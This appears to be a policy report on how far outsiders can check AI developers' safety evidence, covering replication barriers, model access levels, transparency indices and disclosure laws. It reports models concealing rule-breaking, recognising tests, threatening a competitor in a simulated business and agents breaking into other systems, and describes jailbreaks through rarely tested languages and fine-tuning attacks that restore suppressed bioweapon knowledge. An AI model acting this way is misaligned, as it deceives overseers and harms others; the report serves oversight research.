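Assessment writers know their evidence is incomplete and compensate mostly by hedging. Bengio and colleagues use "could not rule out" when discussing AI help with biological weapons and "plausibly" when discussing faster AI progress, and the UN panel attaches "reportedly" to its figure for health conversations. Both assessments also list the evidence they lack, such as incident reports and data on how people use chatbots.

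Stating that company evidence is uncertain is better than false confidence, but it doesn't correct for evidence that leans in one direction. An assessment that had only OpenAI's figure for prompt injection might report that about 0.2% of attacks succeed but that the true rate is uncertain. Readers would then accept a wider range of possible rates but still think 0.2% was the most likely. Gray Swan's result suggests that the most likely rate is higher. If its 15 attempts were independent, its figure would imply about 0.6% per attempt, three times OpenAI's rate. One comparison doesn't justify tripling every company's failure rate, but an assessment could at least say that the reported rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

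The phrase "could not rule out" means only that the tests were not reassuring, but it is especially easy to misread. A worried reader may conclude that the danger is probably real, while a sceptic may think nobody has found any evidence. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra's hacking ability in August and concluded within a month that the danger was real. Its assumption that Astra could help novices with biological weapons is still only a precaution. An assessment that uses the same phrase for both cases leaves out how likely the experts think the danger is, which is what a minister would most want to know.

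Bengio and colleagues mark industry sources with an asterisk to warn readers that a company has an interest in the result, but the asterisk doesn't show which way that interest might bias it. A company benefits from reporting a high hacking score but a low failure rate for its safeguards. Readers who adjust both figures downward would correct the failure rate in the wrong direction.

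## Why outsiders often cannot repeat developers' tests

An outside result such as Gray Swan's can correct a company's figure, but most company figures have no outside result to compare them with. In most sciences, researchers check results through independent replication, where people who neither work for the original team nor take direction from it repeat the test. Outsiders often can't do this with frontier models, for reasons that range from secret test questions to the risk of losing their accounts.

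### Three ways to check a result

An outsider can rerun the developer's own test, test the same claim in a different way, or check the developer's records.

Rerunning a test means using the same questions, model version, prompts and scoring. It exposes lucky scores and reporting errors, but it can also repeat the developer's mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had marked some successful answers as wrong on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. An outsider who reran the challenges with the same grading would probably have got the same incorrect scores.

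A different test of a developer's claim is unlikely to share a flaw in the developer's own test. AISI used its own simulated network to test the hacking ability behind OpenAI's "Critical" rating, so it didn't need OpenAI's questions or software. But when two different tests disagree, it is hard to know whether the developer was wrong or the tests measured different things.

Outsiders can find a result that a company left out only if they see its records, or at least get an honest answer about them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR had to rely on that assurance. Anthropic offered more with its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, promising to show some outside reviewers the redacted passages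 and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

Companies can be selective about outside checks too. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An assessment that calls a finding "independently confirmed" should say what kind of check was done and who set the terms.

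### Secret questions and changing models

Outsiders cannot rerun a test if the developer keeps the questions private. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from a different set of tasks. Part of the 15-point gap could therefore exist because one set was harder, and nobody can check this without both sets.

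Outside testers also need to keep their test questions private. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, to run its private tasks on an open-weight model, METR needs a hosting company that keeps no copy of the data. Anthropic by default keeps what customers send to its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, so a tester who accepts those terms gives Anthropic a copy of the questions. Anthropic plans an alternative that leaves the records on the customer's own systems.

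An outsider who has the test questions also needs the same model. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview from different stages of training, including a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model could do, but it means that an outsider who ran the same tests on the released model and got a lower score would not show that Anthropic was wrong.

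A model can also change while keeping its name. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An assessment that cites either result needs to give the month.

Outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a test because the developer has withdrawn the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June, after the government barred every foreign national from using them. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models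 could also find. Outside researchers could not check this claim by testing the disabled model.

Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations. A similar ban on foreign nationals would exclude at least 38 of the UN panel's 40 members, because the panel can have no more than two members of any nationality.

### Safeguards, hidden reasoning and banned accounts

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky requests, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The safeguards made little difference on a test of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic published only the Mythos scores for its hacking tests. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but its refusals would probably prevent them from repeating those results.

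Outsiders often see a model's answer but not its full reasoning, which might reveal whether the model failed or deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and emailed warnings to some who tried to extract the rest. Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI models, received a warning and complained that the policy got in the way of safety research. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide the full reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it.

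Terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards, which many safety tests require. The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce frames from well-known films. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared and again after Southen opened a new account. There seems to be no reliable count of such bans, or of the tests that researchers never ran because they feared being banned.

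### Time, money and people

AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which companies measure and price AI use, for each test attempt on a simulated network. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the partner price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Ten attempts that used the full allowance would therefore cost between $25,000 and $125,000, probably nearer the lower figure because an agent reads far more than it writes.

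Computing costs have since fallen sharply, to a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, but a tester with a small budget can still underestimate a model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a tester who could afford only fewer tokens would have recorded a weaker result.

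Staff time is harder to buy. To estimate how long a software task a model can handle, METR runs each of its tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in total. The runs should take about a day, but repairs, checks for cheating and human review usually extend the work to at least one or two weeks. As of May 2026, METR had not published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Developers often allow less time than METR needs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. In that time, testers can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that fail.

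Trials with people are the hardest to repeat. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 28 biologists to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten could also use Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve could use Mythos Preview. Each had 16 hours, for a total of 448 hours of expert work, not including grading.

The results of this trial are a good reason to repeat it. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, but participants in an earlier trial averaged only 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The older model is unlikely to be more helpful than its successor, so the difference between the two Opus results probably came from the small groups or from the conditions, since the earlier participants could spread their work over four days instead of three. The same factors might explain some of Mythos Preview's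 lead.

### Dangerous subjects and models that recognise tests

Anyone repeating the virus trial would need Anthropic's grading guide, which includes 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. The guide is close to a troubleshooting manual for making a virus, so Anthropic has good reason to keep it private. Another Anthropic test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. A stranger who tried this on a public model would look just like a criminal to the developer. For such subjects, the realistic goal is for several trusted groups to repeat the tests.

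Like GPT-6 Astra, Mythos Preview could often recognise a test of its behaviour. Outside testers gave early versions of it opportunities to sabotage AI safety research and found no case in which it did so unprompted. In one experiment, the model could tell real use from a test 78% of the time when asked, but it raised the possibility of a test in only 12% of the unprompted runs. The testers therefore advised caution about the finding of no sabotage. Repeating the test would not resolve this uncertainty if the model recognised it every time.

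Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being tested and observed how the model behaved without them. Testers who see only a model's output cannot do this.

### What each level of access reveals

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model, and treat information about the model separately. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs, though the outputs may include the model's full reasoning and the developer may switch off the safeguards.

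| Access | What a tester can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model with its safeguards on | Failures that ordinary users might meet |
| Black-box, safeguards off | Send any request, sometimes read the full reasoning | Abilities that refusals hide |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model (train it further) on chosen data, see the probability of each word, observe some internal states | Suppressed abilities, more precise scores |
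| White-box | Inspect and change all internal states, control how fine-tuning works | Hidden knowledge or behaviour that prompts miss |
| Documents | Read internal results, training details and safety records | Omitted results, mistakes in training |

Word probabilities let testers run a test fewer times. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a tester who sees only the answers needs dozens of attempts to estimate that rate, but one who sees the probabilities may need only one attempt.

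Access to a model's internal states can help when its words are ambiguous. In a few incidents, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then seemed to hide it. Their written reasoning did not always make the intention clear, but Anthropic found internal activity that it associates with concealment and avoiding suspicion, and concluded that the models were aware of the deception. Outsiders who could see only the text could not reach that conclusion or challenge Anthropic's interpretation.

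Documents can reveal things that no test would. Anthropic disclosed that a training error had rewarded Mythos Preview partly for what it wrote in its reasoning. Testers read the reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. A model's word probabilities, for example, can help a competitor work out its size. Developers can reduce such risks by keeping the model on their own servers during testing.

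### Experiments on limited access

In 2024, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. They relied mostly on other researchers' experiments, which suggested that black-box methods often miss backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the idea on a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. They applied eight methods designed to remove its knowledge of biology that might help someone build a weapon, then tried to recover that knowledge with eleven attacks. Five attacks used only prompts, while the other six changed the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it or altering its internal states. The table shows the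 share of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly for four of the eight removal methods. Guessing would score about 0.25.

| Method of forgetting | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
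| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting struck the best balance between removing the knowledge and keeping the model useful. A black-box tester who saw its score rise only from 0.26 to 0.28 would reasonably have reported that the knowledge was gone, but changing the model brought back nearly all of it. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so much that the model's writing was often not fluent.

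The fine-tuning seems mostly to have recovered knowledge the model already had. Sixteen steps were enough to undo leading methods, and the scores rose to about the original model's level, as one would expect if the knowledge had been there all along. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may also have taught the model some of the answers.

Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompt attack. A tester who can fine-tune a model therefore gets a cautious estimate of what a cleverer prompt might later achieve.

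This is strong evidence that prompts can miss knowledge that a developer has suppressed, but weaker evidence of how often that happens in leading models, which are far larger and mostly cannot be altered by outsiders. Much of the case for deeper access also comes from the same few researchers. Casper is an author of the 2024 argument, the 2025 experiment and the 2026 classification of access levels.

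*TamperBench* (2026) should make such experiments easier for others to repeat. It combines attacks and defences in one toolkit, with standard measures of how harmful and how capable a model is after someone has altered it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access because of the model's hacking ability. Only the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, could use it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and listed safety testers among the groups it would prioritise later.

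The partners' terms let them use the model only for cybersecurity. A partner could search its own software for flaws, but had no permission to repeat Anthropic's tests of biology or deception. Most readers of the system card could not use the model at all.

Some outsiders had tested the model before the announcement. Anthropic named METR, Epoch AI and Andon Labs, and said government organisations and other groups had also taken part. It did not name the outsiders who produced several of the most important findings.

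| Anthropic's claim | What outsiders did | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The model is exceptionally good at hacking | AISI ran its own challenges and simulated networks | Attacks on well-defended systems |
| It cannot replace Anthropic's researchers | METR, Epoch AI and unnamed groups ran tests | The staff experience behind the conclusion |
| It gives limited help with new biological weapons | Experts took part in and graded Anthropic's trials | Whether a separate trial would agree |
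| It behaves better than earlier models | Andon Labs and unnamed testers tried earlier versions | Much of the final version's behaviour |

The outsiders mainly used their own tests instead of rerunning Anthropic's. The hacking claim got the best check. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that AISI's analysis backed up Anthropic's claim about finding security flaws. This slightly overstates the support, because AISI used practice systems, whereas Anthropic's most striking claim was that the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The makers of that software were best placed to check that claim.

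One unnamed tester reported that the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated computer for running untrusted programs. This result gives readers a better idea of the model's limits than the headline claim does. It does not contradict Anthropic, since a model can find flaws in some programs and miss them in others.

Outsiders found it much harder to check whether Mythos Preview could replace AI researchers. In one test, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished research project, but the testers had too little time for many experiments. On 8 May, METR added an estimate for an early version of the model and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Anthropic said it had based its conclusion mainly on staff's daily use of the model, and admitted that this was hard to make clear to others.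 Outsiders cannot rerun weeks of staff experience, so the closest substitute is to interview the staff and read the records, as METR did at Anthropic later in the year.

Andon Labs put an early version of an Anthropic model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic thought the final version would behave somewhat better, but said it regretted that it couldn't give Andon Labs access to test that version.

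### Open-weight models

Most of these obstacles disappear when anyone can download a model. The developer cannot change a downloaded copy, take it away or ban a tester from using it. Outsiders can remove the safeguards, inspect the internal states and run the same test years later. Che and colleagues published 64 of their altered models so that other researchers could examine them.

Outsiders can also run tests that the developer skipped. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include attempts to alter the models, even though anyone who downloaded them could make such changes. Independent researchers can run these tests only after the release, when Meta can no longer recall the models.

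Developers usually keep their training data hidden, which limits what outsiders can learn from repeating a test successfully. A tester may confirm that a model scores 80% without knowing whether it can do the work or saw the questions in training. A low score on dangerous biology is also ambiguous, because the developer may have kept the subject out of the training data or suppressed the knowledge afterwards. Fine-tuning the model can help distinguish these cases, because knowledge that returns after a few training steps was probably there before.

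The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench*. Tests of open-weight models are therefore a reasonable guide to what closed models could do a little earlier, but they cannot confirm a developer's claims about its newest model.

### Legal protection for testers

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers two "safe harbours". One would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and the other from losing their accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. OpenAI responded to an early draft that its protection for security researchers also covered academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of that protection remained unclear.

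In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, which left the companies free to set their own terms. It declined partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came more from the companies' control of their own platforms than from copyright law.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers in 2025. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for testers who follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. These conditions address the reasonable worry that a criminal caught getting around a company's safeguards could claim to be doing research.

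Cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. These let the company check who applicants are before they send a suspicious request, but also let it choose who examines its model. A researcher who wanted to test Mythos for deception would not obviously fit either programme.

A safe harbour would protect researchers whom no company had chosen, and it might have saved Southen's Midjourney accounts. It would not give researchers a model without safeguards, an old snapshot or the full reasoning, and it would not have helped anyone repeat Anthropic's virus trial.

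## Unequal disclosure between companies and countries

How much outsiders can check depends first on how much a developer publishes, which varies enormously. A university team and a nonprofit have each tried to measure the differences with an index. The university team's index counts what companies disclose, while the nonprofit's grades how responsibly they behave. Their results are fairly similar for Anthropic and xAI, but not for DeepSeek.

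### Two ways of scoring companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their main model, what the model is like and how people use it. Each yes earns one point. Researchers invited 23 companies to answer. Seven did, and the researchers used public documents to answer for six more. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their marks or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

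The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as openness. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey. Seven outside experts shared the grading of the companies in six areas. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, though xAI had done so for every earlier edition.

| Developer | Country | Transparency score, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety score, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Grade for sharing information, 2026 |
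|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | 2.28 | B- |
| Google | US | 41 | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | US | 31 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | Not scored | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 0.33 | D- |

Transparency scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, with an average of 41. IBM, Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs scored highest. All three sell mainly to businesses, which probably demand more information than consumers do. None of them builds models that rival the strongest (IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 model at about $10 million), so assessments can draw on the most information about the models of least concern.

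DeepSeek ranked just above Meta for transparency but second from last for safety. It had described its model's architecture, the hardware it used and the length of the final training run. OpenAI earned no points for computing power or basic facts about its model, but it earned three of the five points for risks, while DeepSeek earned one. An assessment needs technical information to forecast progress and information about risks to judge danger, and no leading developer supplied much of both.

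Europe's poor showing in both indices depends on a single company, Mistral. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models against criteria drawn from the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B, from the Swiss AI project, scored highest, with 38 points out of 42, compared with an average of 27. The transparency index covers only companies, so it leaves out Apertus. Full openness is still rare, even among developers who let people download their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

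The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM climbed from 64 to 95. Part of the overall fall reflects a harder test, since the researchers kept only nine of their 100 questions unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. OpenAI stopped saying whose computers it trained on, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. In the safety index, xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F between December 2025 and July 2026, and only Meta improved.

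### Objections to the scores

The transparency index gives as much credit for disclosing the water used in training as for reporting risk tests at release. Companies that cooperated by filing their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25.

The index is weak evidence that Chinese developers are more secretive than comparable American ones. American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese companies averaged 29, but neither Chinese company filed a report. Among the companies that didn't file, the two Chinese ones scored slightly higher than the three American ones, which averaged 25. The index also covers few companies, and the researchers warn that their English-language searches may have missed some documents, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching.

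The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, when compiling its safety index, it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of voluntary publication, but reviewers could still weigh the evidence in each area as they liked. Two of the ten indicators for sharing information reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could publish every test result it has and still lose marks on both.

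The choice of model matters too. The reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they graded. Anthropic had published two such trials for Mythos Preview in April, so the index presumably covered a different Anthropic model.

### Long cards, late cards and missing ones

The documents behind these scores vary just as much. Anthropic's September 2026 system card has more than 200 pages. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Alibaba let anyone download Qwen 3 but earned none of the transparency index's ten points for risks and built-in safeguards.

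A late card gives an assessment's writers something to cite, unlike a missing one. Alibaba's score of zero means that it published too little to earn a point, not that it did no safety testing.

### What is known about Chinese developers

Moonshot, a Beijing company that neither index covers, disclosed in October 2026 that its new model was very good at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot didn't have to publish these scores. Outsiders have been able to download the model since 4 November and can test whether further training restores the lost skill.

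Other Chinese developers have also published more lately. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, covered Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their tasks in October. Both came after the safety index stopped collecting evidence, so its grades for these companies may already be too low.

Some of the most useful evidence about Chinese models comes from outside the companies, and part of it is available only in Chinese. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. It gave most of its results without naming the models, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Readers can therefore see how the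 group performed but can't compare a model's result with what its developer published. CAICT later tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports.

Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

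Few people present this evidence to an international audience. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and helped the transparency index's researchers approach Chinese companies. This work is valuable, but it leaves two major sources on Chinese developers partly dependent on the same person's contacts.

Foreign governments fill some of the gaps in what developers disclose. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. The center could run this test because DeepSeek's model weights are downloadable. However, a rival government chose what to test, so assessors should look for a second result from another source.

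Chinese companies publish little about safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a Shanghai AI conference, found that leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. A company that tests to satisfy a regulator has little reason to show anyone else the results. Several people also blamed American limits on chip exports, which they thought left companies with less computing power for testing, though this argument also serves companies that want the limits lifted. The explanation is plausible for long tests of agents but less so for ordinary question sets, which need very little computing power compared with training.

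### How openness can look like danger

Suppose two developers, Aspen and Birch, sell similar chatbots. Aspen investigates every serious incident and publishes a complete list each year. Birch publishes nothing, so the public learns only of incidents that journalists discover.

| | Aspen | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 million |
| Serious incidents in a year | 40 | 120 |
| Incidents the public knows about | 40 | 3 |
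| True rate per million users | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Apparent rate per million users | 0.4 | 0.06 |

Birch's chatbot causes six times as many incidents per user as Aspen's. But 40 of the 43 public incidents involve Aspen's chatbot, so its rate appears to be nearly seven times Birch's.

An assessment may exclude Birch because its record is incomplete and use Aspen's rate for the whole industry. That gives 0.4 incidents per million users, when the true rate for the two companies together is about 1.1. The calculation omits Birch's 50 million users, who face the greater risk.

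The error can get worse if bad publicity persuades Aspen to stop publishing. If journalists then discover only one of its 40 incidents the next year, the public total falls from 43 to 4. AI would seem more than ten times safer, even though the actual number of incidents had not changed.

OpenAI was mildly penalized in this way. It was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external tests related to internal use of its models, and it admitted that staff had used them widely before outsiders finished testing. The institute then advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. It gave no other company that advice, though others may do the same or worse. The admission can't have hurt OpenAI much, since it still shared the top grade for risk assessment.

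The index mostly makes the opposite error, giving companies lower grades for disclosing little. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies failed on governance. Companies that disclose little therefore look better in incident counts and worse in safety grades, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

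### Languages, places and governments

Evidence about AI can leave people out because of the language they speak as well as the product they use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that AI still does not perform consistently well across languages, and that most of the data and expertise for testing it are in the places where companies build it.

Safeguards can fail in languages that developers have neglected. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several rarely tested languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. At least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with about 1% in English. GPT-4 is old and newer models may do much better, but assessors shouldn't assume that a failure rate measured in English applies to other languages. Companies also have little commercial reason to test languages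 with few speakers. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market.

Governments also have unequal access to developers' evidence. British and American testers have examined some models before release under agreements with developers. Chinese regulators receive security assessments that companies must file before offering a chatbot to the public. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. If an international assessment makes a cautious claim, a British minister can ask the UK AI Security Institute about the evidence behind it, but a Kenyan minister has only the published text.

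Even well-informed governments have gaps in what they know, and these gaps differ between countries. The Asia Society found that Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, so their files may contain little about catastrophic misuse. That may be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control.

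### How an assessment could correct for this

An assessment should state whose users a figure covers. In the example, it could report 0.4 incidents per million for two-thirds of users and state that it has no reliable figure for the rest. It should also identify who discovered each failure, so that readers don't assume a product is unusually dangerous when its developer has simply searched thoroughly for failures.

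A company that publishes all its incidents can help writers estimate how many occurred at a company that publishes none. If journalists independently discovered one of Aspen's 40 incidents, their catch rate is about 2.5%. At that rate, the three known incidents at Birch would imply a total of about 120. The estimate is very rough, because a catch rate based on one incident could plausibly be as high as 13%. That would imply only 23 incidents at Birch, which is still a much better estimate than three. Both figures also assume that journalists watch the two companies equally closely, which is unlikely if one of them operates mainly in a country with a restricted press.

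Writers can compare the test results that closed developers publish with outside researchers' results from the same tests on the open-weight Qwen, Kimi, Llama and Mistral models. Where no outside researcher has run a test on these models, writers can list that test as a research priority.

Writers could also search for Chinese-language evidence as systematically as they search for English-language evidence, and ask CAICT to name the models it tested or at least give the range of their scores. Inviting major Chinese developers to review drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, as American developers already do, would be an easy improvement. Each safety result should come with a list of the languages and countries covered by the test, so a government can see whether anyone has tested the model on people like its own citizens.

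## Laws that require developers to disclose evidence

Laws can narrow the gap between candid and secretive companies by requiring both to disclose the same minimum. The European Union, California and several other governments now have disclosure laws that cover frontier developers, and most took effect in the past two years. The table shows the main ones as of December 2026. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶, because more training usually produces a more capable model.

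| Law | Who must report | What officials receive | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against model developers since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Technical documents on request; serious incidents "without undue delay" | A summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
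| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework; a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
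| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ calculations | Results of risk assessment and risk management | Nothing from these filings | 30 million won (about $20,000) for defying an order |
| China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and details of the algorithm | A list of registered services | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

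For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged.

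The Act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 supplies the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a model report when it puts one of the most capable models on the EU market. The report explains how the developer assessed the risks, what outside evaluators did, which safeguards it uses and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. After a serious incident, a first report is due within 2 days for a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

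These model reports probably come closer than any other regular filing to what an international assessment needs, but the AI Office receives them in confidence. Companies that follow the code have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally require the company to reduce a risk. A company can be fined just for refusing a demand for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For an evaluation, the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. Legally, this is far more access than outside testers usually get, but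 the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

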